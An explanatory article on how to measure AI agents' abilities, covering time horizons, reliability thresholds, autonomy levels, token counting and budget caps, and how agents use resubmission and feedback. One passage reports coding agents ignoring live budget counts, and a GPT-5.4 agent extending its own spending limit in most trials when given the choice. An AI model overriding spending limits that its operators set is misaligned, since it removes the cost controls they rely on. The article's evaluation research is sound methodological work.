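# Measuring what AI agents can do at a given token budget

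## What a claim about an agent's ability must specify

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, using tools, seeing what they return, and choosing its next action. Researchers evaluate agents by giving them tasks with checkable outcomes, such as repairing a program or training a small model, and recording how often they succeed. Many AI developers have committed to using such measurements to decide which safeguards their systems need (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*).

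A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. An agent uses tokens at every step, as the model reads the task and the record of its work so far, often writes out some reasoning, and then writes a command. The computation this requires is called test-time compute, as distinct from the computation used to train the model. Evaluators usually limit it with a token budget, the most tokens an agent may use on one task before the test stops it. A run is a single attempt at a task.

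A model cannot open a file or execute a program by itself. The software around it, called the harness (or scaffold in many papers), does that, so test results always describe a model and a harness together. The basic harness in the experiments of Kwa and colleagues let the model use Python and Bash commands. The model wrote one command, the harness executed it and returned the output, and this repeated until the model submitted an answer or reached a usage limit. For OpenAI's o1, the team used a more elaborate harness, Triframe, in which the model drafts a plan, proposes six possible actions and scores each of them twice before the harness executes the best. One action therefore takes many more tokens under Triframe than under the basic harness.

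Suppose a developer announces that its agent "can do five-hour software tasks". The announcement gives the difficulty of the tasks but omits the reliability threshold (the success probability at which the developer counts the ability as present), the autonomy level (how much direction, correction or approval a person provides during the work) and the token budget. A usable claim would be that the agent succeeds half of the time on software tasks that take a skilled professional five hours, with no human help after the opening instruction and at most ten million tokens per run. Changing any one of these terms may require changing the others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares testing a model on a restrictive budget to examining a human expert under severe time pressure, since a failure may mean only that the model ran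 out of tokens.

### Task difficulty in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds with a stated probability. Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the measure, started with 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Most of the rest took from one minute to 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems with a fixed length of eight hours.

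The team then timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of experience on average and made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which suits the data because the times are roughly log-normal and a few very slow attempts would distort an ordinary average. The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

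Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and every run counted as a success or a failure. Where a task had a continuous score, success meant reaching a threshold that represented human performance. For each agent separately, the team fitted a logistic curve to the results:

p(success) = σ( β × (log h − log t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task in human time, and the fit finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's record. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the predicted success rate is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of length, going from one hour to two changes the odds of success by the same factor as going from four to eight. Each task in a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so that many variants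 of one puzzle do not dominate the fit. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes by this method, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

The human hours in this measure depend on who does the task. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some issues from one of METR's own code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A five-hour task is thus closer to five hours for a capable newcomer than for someone who knows the project. The timings are also noisy. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's "true" length.

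*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

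The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the curve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, revised the earlier suite and enlarged it from 170 to 228 tasks. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though only five of those 31 had human timings. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time for horizons since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. The models themselves had not changed, so a horizon should be quoted with the version of the suite used to measure it. By May 2026, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on this suite.

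A claim about an agent's ability should also specify the kind of work. In a January note on the limitations of the time-horizon metric, METR (2026) reported time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where the work called for judgment. For instance, when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

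### The reliability threshold

A 50% success rate is convenient to estimate but too low for many uses. The fitted curve yields a horizon for any other probability p by rearrangement:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours and a slope of 0.6 in log-odds per doubling of task length has an 80% horizon of about one hour. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the task must be shorter by a factor of about five. Extending the curve gives horizons of 24 minutes at 90% and about 90 seconds at 99%. (METR's formula uses the natural logarithm of task length, so the same slope becomes 0.6/0.693, or about 0.87, and the results don't change.)

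The same data can therefore give one agent a five-hour horizon at 50% success and a one-hour horizon at 80%. This fivefold gap is realistic, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across their models. But the gap depends on the slope, and with a slope of 1 per doubling, the agent's 80% horizon would be about 1 hour 55 minutes. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can thus have very different horizons at the reliability a user needs.

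The figures for high reliability are less certain than they look. The curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement, and results at one end of the curve shift estimates at the other. METR showed this with Claude Opus 4.6 by counting every task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this change could only improve the model's record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The 99% horizon of 90 seconds given above is only an extrapolation. METR estimates that measuring it would take around 300 highly diverse tasks at each level of length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves.

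A 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length. METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, breaks down GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes its horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the average may be a poor guide for a user with a particular task in mind.

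### The autonomy level

Scales of autonomy are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It names its five levels after the role left to the user.

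| Level | User's role | How the work divides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out work; the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks the user for expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for a go-ahead in specified risky situations |
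| 5 | Observer | The agent acts alone; the user can only monitor it |

Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels of autonomy with one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI, and one agent whose model and tools stay the same. At level 1, the user decides to search for reports and the agent suggests search terms. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan, which the user edits before the two split the work. At level 3, the user can comment, pause the agent or ask for changes, but may be unable to take over the work directly. They treat autonomy as a design decision, not a by-product of capability, so a very capable agent ranks low on the scale if it has to consult its user before every action.

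A claim that gives an agent's level should name the scale or, better still, describe what the human did, because published scales use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the scale of Morris and colleagues (2023) as assigning the roles to the AI. Level 2 on that scale, "consultant", is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it. In Feng's scale, the user is the consultant and the agent leads.

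METR's horizons come from runs close to the top of Feng's scale. The agent receives its instructions and works alone until it submits an answer or reaches a limit. As of January 2026, METR had no tasks with back-and-forth between agent and human. METR therefore noted that if an AI someday had a three-year horizon, it could not tell from its data whether the AI would match a person working with a manager's usual feedback or one working entirely alone.

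A horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, rated by how long they take a human. METR explicitly rejects reading it as the time an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. An agent can also run for a long time without having a long horizon, for example by solving a thousand separate mathematics problems that would each take a human an hour.

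### Why the budget went unstated

A capability curve plots an agent's performance against the token budget it uses. The curve reaches a plateau where more budget brings almost no further gain. If every model in a comparison plateaus before reaching the cap, the exact cap makes no difference to the scores, and an evaluator can leave it out without misleading anyone.

Kwa and colleagues relied on this condition. They set token limits high enough for success rates to level off, and for most of the models they plotted, success rates leveled off far below the maximum token limit. The failed runs they examined help explain why. In 12 of 31 failures, a GPT-4 model repeated an action that had already failed, and in 16 of 32 failures, o1 gave up early. More tokens would have done little to prevent either kind of failure. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK AI Security Institute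 (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives a similar account of older systems. They lost track of their work, recovered badly from errors and planned poorly, so a larger budget mostly raised the cost of a run and did little to improve the result.

This evidence had limits even in 2025. The plot of success against cost left out o3 and o4-mini, two of the newest models in the study. The harnesses also made little use of test-time compute, and more than 80% of successful runs cost under a tenth of what a human expert would have charged. The plateaus were therefore shown only for those models in those harnesses. METR still checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens, which treats the budget as a requirement to meet rather than a variable.

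The assumption began to fail in cybersecurity tests from November 2025. AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical settings allowed. AISI's later *More compute, more capability* reported gains from larger budgets in software engineering and mathematics as well. It also found that newer models gained more than older ones, so a fixed cap could understate the newer models' scores and time horizons.

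## Choosing the unit: tokens, money, time or computation

To vary the budget, an evaluator must first choose a unit for it. Inspect, UK AISI's open-source software for running evaluations, can limit a run by messages, turns, tokens, clock time or money (UK AISI, *inspect ai*). There is no fixed rate for converting one unit into another, and the choice can change which agent looks better. For example, agents on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison, rank in a different order by cost than by tokens.

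### How an agent's tokens add up

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness resends the whole history of the run at every turn. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as multi-turn chats about code, mainly because of this repeated input.

Suppose that each of 100 turns adds 2,000 tokens to the history. The model processes 2,000 tokens in the first turn, 4,000 in the second and 200,000 in the last. The finished history contains 200,000 distinct tokens, but the count for the run is

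2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10.1 million.

If each of n turns adds a tokens, the count is a × n(n + 1)/2, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples it. A 200-turn run that adds 2,000 tokens per turn would use 40.2 million tokens.

Providers charge much less for rereading text they have cached. Caching stores the intermediate results of processing the text, so the model does not have to process it again. If rereading a token costs a tenth as much as reading it the first time, the 200,000 new tokens count in full and the 9.9 million reread tokens count as 990,000, for a weighted total of about 1.2 million.

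Records of real agents also show that most input is read from cache. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Of 992.5 million tokens, 94.8% were cache reads and 0.36% were output, or about 260 cached tokens read for each token written. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of agents that repair software bugs, cache reads made up 96% of the input.

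Rereading also makes a task's token use depend on what came before it. In the Claude Code record, the average turn read 70,000 cached tokens at the start of a session and 372,000 near the end, while output per turn stayed about the same. An evaluator who runs several tasks in one session therefore counts the history of earlier tasks in the token use of later ones. Starting every run with an empty history avoids this.

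### Counting rules in use

McFadyen and colleagues, at AISI, count all input, output and reasoning tokens at full weight. Other evaluators count only output, which includes reasoning. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, use a weighted rule:

weighted tokens = uncached input + (cached input ÷ 10) + (2 × output)

Their benchmark tests whether an agent can build a cheap way to label millions of items, and each run may use 5 million weighted tokens. The table below applies the three rules to the 100-turn example, assuming that the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens added in each turn, tools return the other 1,500, and all rereading comes from the cache.

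| Counting rule | Total after 100 turns | Turn in which the run reaches 5 million |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens at full weight (McFadyen and colleagues) | 10.1 million | 71st |
| Weighted tokens (Sonthalia and colleagues) | 1.24 million | 212th |
| Output only | 50,000 | 10,000th |

A "5-million-token budget" is ambiguous without a rule for which tokens count. The full count, which includes the history the model rereads at each step, is the easiest to reproduce. But rereading makes up most of it, so it partly measures how the harness manages the history. A harness that replaces old turns with a summary (compaction) gets a lower count even if the agent does the same work.

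Counting only output tokens removes this effect. UK AISI's *Setting limits*, part of the Inspect documentation, notes that a growing conversation does not affect such a limit. McFadyen and colleagues set their budgets in total tokens but use output tokens to compare how efficiently different models solve a task. However, an output limit lets an agent read any amount of material without using up its budget. It also counts hidden reasoning together with visible answers. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), which had models respond to text with emojis, Grok-4-Fast used about 295 output tokens to produce two or three emojis, while the other seven systems used between 1.4 and 4.4 tokens per emoji. That gap reflects the models' reasoning settings more than their efficiency at the task.

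Weighted tokens come closer to what a user pays. The rule of Sonthalia and colleagues would reduce the 992.5 million tokens in the Claude Code record to about 150 million, but its weights are rough. In the September 2026 prices they list for ten models, cached input costs a tenth to a fifth as much as uncached input, and output costs three to six times as much as uncached input, so the rule's weight of 2 for output is too low. Using 5 million weighted tokens with Claude Opus 5 would cost $25 if all were uncached input and $62.50 if all were output. Inspect lets evaluators write their own formula, such as 10% of input plus all output. An evaluator who reports a weighted total should also publish the count for each type of token, so that readers can apply other weights.

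The budget for a run is separate from the limit on reasoning in a single model call. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, within total budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run on their main benchmarks. Anthropic's *Task budgets* also distinguishes, for developers, between an "effort" setting, which controls how thoroughly the model reasons at each step, and a task budget, which covers the whole run. Raising only the run budget lets an agent take more steps but not think longer before each one, so a report should state both limits.

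### Why tokens differ between models

Different models use different tokenizers to split text into tokens. In an example from *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens with one tokenizer and nine with another. The differences persist over long texts. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual performance, the tokenizer of Claude 4.7 and 4.8 averages 3.1 characters per token in English, against about 4.2 to 4.8 for others, including those of earlier Claude models. The same English text therefore takes roughly 35% to 55% more tokens with the newer Claude tokenizer, so a fixed token cap covers less text than it does with the others, even those from the same developer.

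The gaps can be much larger in other languages. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) found that Marathi text takes five times as many tokens as the equivalent English with GPT-4's tokenizer, but 1.8 times as many with GPT-4o's. The study left out Claude and Gemini because they have no public tokenizer. Dividing the token count by the length of the text does not solve the problem, because the result depends on the unit of length. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Bangla took fewer tokens than English per byte but twice as many per character.

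The amount of computation per token also varies. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard estimate that a model reading new text performs about 2N arithmetic operations per token, where N is the number of parameters it uses for that token, plus an amount that grows with the length of the text. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token therefore does about ten times as much arithmetic as one that uses 10 billion. Counting operations would correct for this difference, but developers of leading models rarely disclose the sizes needed for the calculation, so Vartziotis and colleagues had to work with upper and lower guesses.

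Arithmetic also accounts for only part of the cost. To write a token, the hardware must move the model's parameters and the stored history through memory. Providers usually serve many requests together in a batch, which spreads the first of these costs. For each token written, Aun and colleagues put the memory traffic of one request at

W/n + K

where W is the size of the parameters in use, n is the number of requests in the batch, and K is the size of the request's own stored history. If n identical requests each produce T tokens, serving them together takes T(W + nK) of traffic, and serving them one at a time takes nT(W + K), which is more. A meter that ignores other users' traffic and simply adds up requests must give both cases the same total, so it cannot match the true cost in both. An evaluator therefore cannot work out the exact cost of a run from its token log alone. In the team's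 simulations, charging a flat rate per token mispriced customers' use by a factor of 7.36. Adjusting for the model and the length of its context reduced the factor to 2.39, and correcting for batching reduced it to 1.06.

The same work casts doubt on the usual weight of one-tenth for cached text. Caching saves the first processing of a passage, but the model still reads the stored results for every token it writes. For a small reference model writing 420 tokens, Aun and colleagues calculate that a cached token should count for 64% as much as a new one. The energy estimates of Vartziotis and colleagues for a typical Claude Code request imply about 28%. Both figures come from models of the hardware, and nobody has checked the second against metered energy for such long histories. Still, both are well above 10%, so the usual weight is better treated as a price than as an estimate of computation.

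A model also does nearly the same amount of computation for an obvious token as for a difficult one. *What Does a Token Cost?* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of that computation is necessary. The study took correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, written by a model with 72 billion parameters, and checked whether smaller models could predict each token from the correct text before it. A model with 0.5 billion parameters predicted 92% to 95% of the tokens. The study then estimated the operations needed for each token as the number used by the smallest model that predicted it, or twice the number used by the largest model if none did. The 10% of tokens that needed the most computation accounted for 64% to 80% of the estimated operations.

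In the main test, the small model always started from correct text, so these results do not mean that a small model can replace a large one for 90% of a run. Accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points when the small model had to write up to 64 tokens by itself before the large model resumed, and by 54 points when it wrote the entire answer. A few difficult tokens can decide whether an answer is right, but a token count weights all tokens equally.

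### Money and clock time

Money puts models of different sizes on one scale and takes account of the type of token. At the September 2026 prices for Claude Sonnet 5, the tokens in the Claude Code record would cost about $345, of which $188 would pay for cache reads and $36 for output. Without the caching discounts, the bill would be about $2,000. (The engineer used several models, so these are not the actual costs.)

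Agents given the same token cap can cost very different amounts to run. In *Agent in a Bottle*, the average cost of a run ranged from $0.22 to $29.02 under the same 5-million-token cap. Some of that range is due to agents stopping early, but differences in price also contribute. GLM 5.3 Flash achieved 39% of the possible improvement over a trivial baseline for $0.81 per run, while Opus 5 achieved 42% for $29.02.

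Money is an unstable unit because prices can change while models stay the same. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that reasoning models went from 83 times the price of other models to 0.51 times within two quarters, after the release of DeepSeek-R1. A provider may also sell below cost or charge a large margin. A result in dollars therefore needs a date, a price list and token counts so that others can recalculate it.

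Clock time matters to a user with a deadline, but it is a poor measure of resources. Ten attempts run in parallel may take no longer than one and cost ten times as much. Busy servers also slow a run without giving the agent any more computation. Inspect offers "working time", which subtracts known waits, such as those caused by a provider's rate limits. UK AISI's *inspect ai.util* warns that this can undercount when an agent does several things at once, because work done by one part while another waits is not counted.

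Some evaluators limit messages or turns instead. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen et al., 2026) uses limits of 15, 30 and 50 messages to represent low, medium and high test-time compute. Such limits are easy to enforce, but one turn may contain a short command and another a long stretch of reasoning, and the model rereads more history on later turns.

McFadyen and colleagues had to convert turn and time limits into tokens to compare their budgets with earlier practice, because 42 of the 61 published sources they reviewed gave no token limit. They recorded how many tokens their own runs had used by the point at which each published limit would have stopped them, averaged the totals for each model, and took the median across models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, limits of 50 to 250 turns came to between 473,000 and 16 million tokens, so five times as many turns meant about 34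 times as many tokens. The conversion holds only for similar models and harnesses.

### Costs outside the token count

A run's token total usually covers only the model under test. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, exclude tokens used by the separate models that judge answers and detect repetition. This is reasonable when the judge is used only for testing. But if users would need a judge to pick the best of several answers, its tokens are part of what the capability requires.

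Tools can do much work that is not included in token counts. Each agent in *Agent in a Bottle* had a graphics processor for up to ten hours. In two runs, Sonnet 5 processed millions of items with an existing small language model, whose work did not count toward the token budget. When the task is research, experiments can add a further cost, as in METR's study of work on NanoGPT, a small language model.

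Logs can also omit part of the agent's own work. Claude Code can hand a subtask to a subagent, a second copy of the assistant with its own history. Vartziotis and colleagues found that the main session's log recorded only the subagent's final call, which understated the tokens used on these subtasks by a factor of ten. An evaluator whose harness allows delegation should also collect the subagents' logs.

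Failed runs cost money too, and leaving them out favours some models more than others. Bai and colleagues compared token use on 230 tasks that all eight of their models solved and 100 that none solved. GPT-5 used less than half a million extra tokens on the unsolved tasks, while Kimi-K2 used about two million extra. One remedy is to report the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If each run costs $10 and a quarter of runs succeed, each success costs $40.

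### Matching the unit to the purpose

Total tokens are the best main unit for tracking one model family over time, because price changes do not affect them. The evaluator should keep the harness and counting rule fixed, report each type of token, and also use output tokens to measure efficiency. When a new release changes the tokenizer, running the same text through both versions gives a conversion factor. A large change in model size is harder to correct for, so the evaluator should also report cost when one occurs.

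For a buying decision, the unit should be money per success, including the cost of failed runs, tools and any judge the buyer would need. In a July note on metrics of model ability, METR (2026) describes comparing agents by the least money each needs to reach a target score. This method gives no figure for an agent that never reaches the target. Buyers also care about mistakes and delays, and *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) assigns a price to each. On difficult mathematics questions, reasoning models were generally the better choice once an error cost more than $10, provided that waiting cost no more than $5 a minute. When waiting cost $10 a minute, the threshold rose to $100 per error.

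To estimate what an adversary could afford, the evaluator should start with a sum of money and convert it into tokens separately for each model. At September 2026 prices, $1,000 buys 200 million tokens of uncached input for Opus 5, or about 6.7 billion for GLM 5.3 Flash. List prices are only a starting point, because an adversary with its own hardware can run an openly released model for the cost of the machines and electricity, and one with stolen access may pay nothing. Clock time is a weak constraint, because a well-funded adversary can run many attempts at once. The estimate should therefore cover a range of sums and include parallel attempts, and the evaluator should redo it when prices fall.

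## Setting the cap and the rules for spending it

After choosing a unit, the evaluator has to decide how many each run gets and what the agent may do with them. A 10-million-token test that accepts only the agent's first answer differs from one that lets the agent revise its answer until the tokens run out. Evaluators often leave such rules out of their reports. Of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 28 did not report a limit on submissions, and the other 33 allowed only one.

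The team's own experiment tested six models, three successive releases from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). All six used the same simple harness on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five times without, for about 24,000 runs in total.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Token cap per run |
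|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Jobs done through a command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench (hard subset) | Medical conversations, graded against doctors' criteria | 100 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 100 | 5 million |

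The team also reused AISI's earlier data from two cybersecurity tests. One has 71 separate tasks, which ten models attempted with up to 50 million tokens per run. The other is a 32-step exercise on a simulated company network, which five models attempted with up to 100 million. Agents in these tests always received correctness feedback, so the effect of feedback can't be measured from this data.

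### How large a cap

Some caps are too small to test anything. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, had agents repair short programs under tight token limits. Their original formula for setting caps failed in a trial because the medium cap was too small for even a first model call on seven of the eleven tasks in one set. They then set caps as multiples of the tokens one attempt uses. In a log, a cap that is too small shows up as runs that end before the agent has tried anything.

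A cap that is merely tight is harder to spot, but one sign is a high share of runs that end at the cap. McFadyen and colleagues found that agents running without feedback used up the budget in 34.5% of attempts on TerminalBench, 7.9% on SWE-Bench Pro and under 6% on each of the other three benchmarks. TerminalBench was also the only benchmark on which all six models were still improving noticeably at the cap.

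Reaching the cap doesn't prove that more tokens would help, since they may only prolong a run that has already gone wrong. The direct way to check is to raise the cap and repeat the test. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes such a check on Opus 4.5, which had shown no clear plateau in the Claude Code harness at 8 million tokens. Raising the cap to 32 million barely changed its time horizon. By contrast, AISI found that about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks were solved only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million.

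Cost per success can help in choosing the cap. It starts high, because few runs succeed on a very small budget, then falls as the cap rises, and eventually climbs again as the extra tokens go to runs that still fail. AISI suggests looking for the cap where it is lowest. That suits a buyer better than someone estimating the limits of a model. Suppose 20 of 100 runs succeed under a small cap at an average cost of $4 per run, and 28 succeed under a large cap at an average of $10. Cost per success rises from $20 to about $36, so the rule favours the small cap, even though eight more runs succeed under the large one. At its 50-million-token cap, AISI paid only about $10 per run on average and never more than $60.

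The evaluator must also decide how to treat unfinished work. Nabi and colleagues' harness did not count answers that arrived after the cap. They note that SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, instead submits whatever edits exist when the money runs out. An agent with a nearly complete repair could fail under the first rule and pass under the second.

### Turn limits, time limits and compaction

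A turn or time limit can end a run long before it reaches the token cap. This flattens the curve, which a reader may mistake for a plateau in the model's ability. When this happens, the stopping reasons will show that many runs hit the turn or time limit with most of their tokens unused. TerminalBench's time limits range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours per task, with a median of 15 minutes, so a slow server can also lower a score.

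McFadyen and colleagues set time limits on single steps instead of the whole run. The harness stopped any tool call after 180 seconds and returned an error, and the agent could then try something else. If a model call took more than 90 minutes, the team discarded the run and repeated it, so that a stalled server did not count as a failure by the model. A limit on tool calls can be too short for tasks that need long computations. If so, the same timeout error will recur throughout the failed runs.

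Long runs also need compaction, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The smallest window among the six models was 200,000 tokens. The agent in the earlier example, which added 2,000 tokens per turn, would fill this window after 100 turns, having used a total of 10.1 million tokens. Without compaction, the run would end there, and two-thirds of a 30-million-token cap would go unused. The team's harness had the model summarize the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. This agent would reach that point after 65 turns and a total of 4.3 million tokens, then continue from a short history. At that rate, 30 million tokens would allow more than 400 turns.

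If compaction is missing or broken, runs stop at similar token counts well below the cap. Poor summaries are harder to detect because the run continues, but the agent repeats experiments or loses facts it had established. A summary should therefore record failures as well as findings. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the search system has the model note why an approach failed and what to try next.

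McFadyen and colleagues used compaction in every run, so they cannot separate its effect from that of a larger budget. AISI likewise could not say how much of the gain in its cybersecurity tests came from the harness rather than the model.

### Telling the agent its budget

An agent that isn't told its budget may stop long before using it. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro hard research questions and a limit on web searches. The agent averaged 13.8 searches per question with a limit of 30 and 14.2 with a limit of 100. It stopped because it concluded that it had an answer or was stuck, so its performance would have plateaued at higher limits for reasons that had little to do with the model's ability.

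The researchers then added a message after every tool result showing the remaining budget. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. With the message and a limit of 10 searches, Gemini scored 12.8%, about the same as its 12.6% with a limit of 100 and no message.

The message also contained advice on using the budget well, so the gain may not be due to the numbers alone. Nabi and colleagues used a placebo to separate the two effects. Some agents worked under a cap without being told, others were told the cap, and a third group received a sentence of similar length unrelated to budgets. The main test had 544 runs in each group.

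| Condition | Repairs completed |
|---|---|
| No budget cap | 73.5% |
| Cap, no added sentence | 53.5% |
| Cap, unrelated sentence | 60.7% |
| Cap, budget announced | 57.9% |

The budget announcement seems to add 4.4 points compared with no message, but the unrelated sentence added 7.2. The 2.8-point difference between them could be chance. Any test of a budget message therefore needs to compare it with another message.

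These results are consistent with those of Liu and colleagues. The search agents stopped too soon, with plenty of budget left, so a reminder could help them. The repair agents had only 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts, so knowing their budget did little to help them plan. They also ran on small open models.

Larger models can ignore the information too. Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, from a company that sells spending controls, reports that coding agents given a live count of their remaining tokens never mentioned it in more than 14,000 messages and did not change their spending. When a GPT-5.4 agent reached its limit and had to choose between stopping and extending its budget, it extended the budget 79% of the time with neutral wording and 97% when extension was the default.

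Training can change how a model responds to a stated budget. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, told two small models their total and remaining budget at every turn. Before training, the models struggled to finish tasks within the budget. Training that penalised overspending taught them to adjust their work to the stated budget, including budgets they had not seen in training. The effect of telling an agent its budget therefore depends on the model, and an evaluator cannot assume that a result for one generation holds for the next.

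Telling the agent its budget can also do harm. *Lost in Context* reports that models sometimes give up early on tasks they have the skills to complete when they believe they have little room left, a pattern it calls "context anxiety". METR, which shows agents their remaining tokens, watches for a burst of submissions just before the cap, which would suggest that agents are rushing to hand in unfinished work. If agents stop with most of the budget unused, the evaluator should try a clearer message or a larger stated budget on a few tasks. The report should include the exact wording of the message, since even an irrelevant sentence can change the score.

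### Submissions and feedback

If an agent can submit only once, a small slip can look like a lack of ability. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks, and had to rescore those runs. One submission is too few if many failed runs contain nearly correct answers or if success jumps when a pilot test allows a second attempt.

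McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run. After each one, the harness prompted the agent to consider whether its approach was likely to be right, then refine the answer or try something substantially different. In one condition, the agent received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other, it received correctness feedback, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. HealthBench gives partial credit, so the agent received its score there. In the analysis of submissions, a HealthBench run counted as successful if its best answer scored above the median of 0.38.

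The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose between the first submission and the last useful one.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 14.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 14.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 17.3 |

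Resubmission helped on every benchmark, but the number of submissions needed to get 90% of the gain varied. It was three on FrontierMath and HealthBench, and 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. On TerminalBench, it was 14 without feedback and five with it.

Feedback clearly affected eventual success on only two benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. On the exam, it doubled the success rate between the first submission and the end of the run. Successful runs with feedback used slightly more submissions than those without, which suggests that feedback helped mainly by keeping agents searching after a wrong answer. The team had removed multiple-choice questions, where an agent could have tried every option.

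Whether these gains should count in a claim about ability depends on whether users would have the same feedback in practice. A programmer can run tests and a mathematician may have a proof checker, so correctness feedback is realistic for their work. Someone asking an expert question usually has no such check, so the 9.3-point gain is the better guide to what they could expect. In the data, overly generous feedback appears as late success after a string of short, quite different answers with little work between them.

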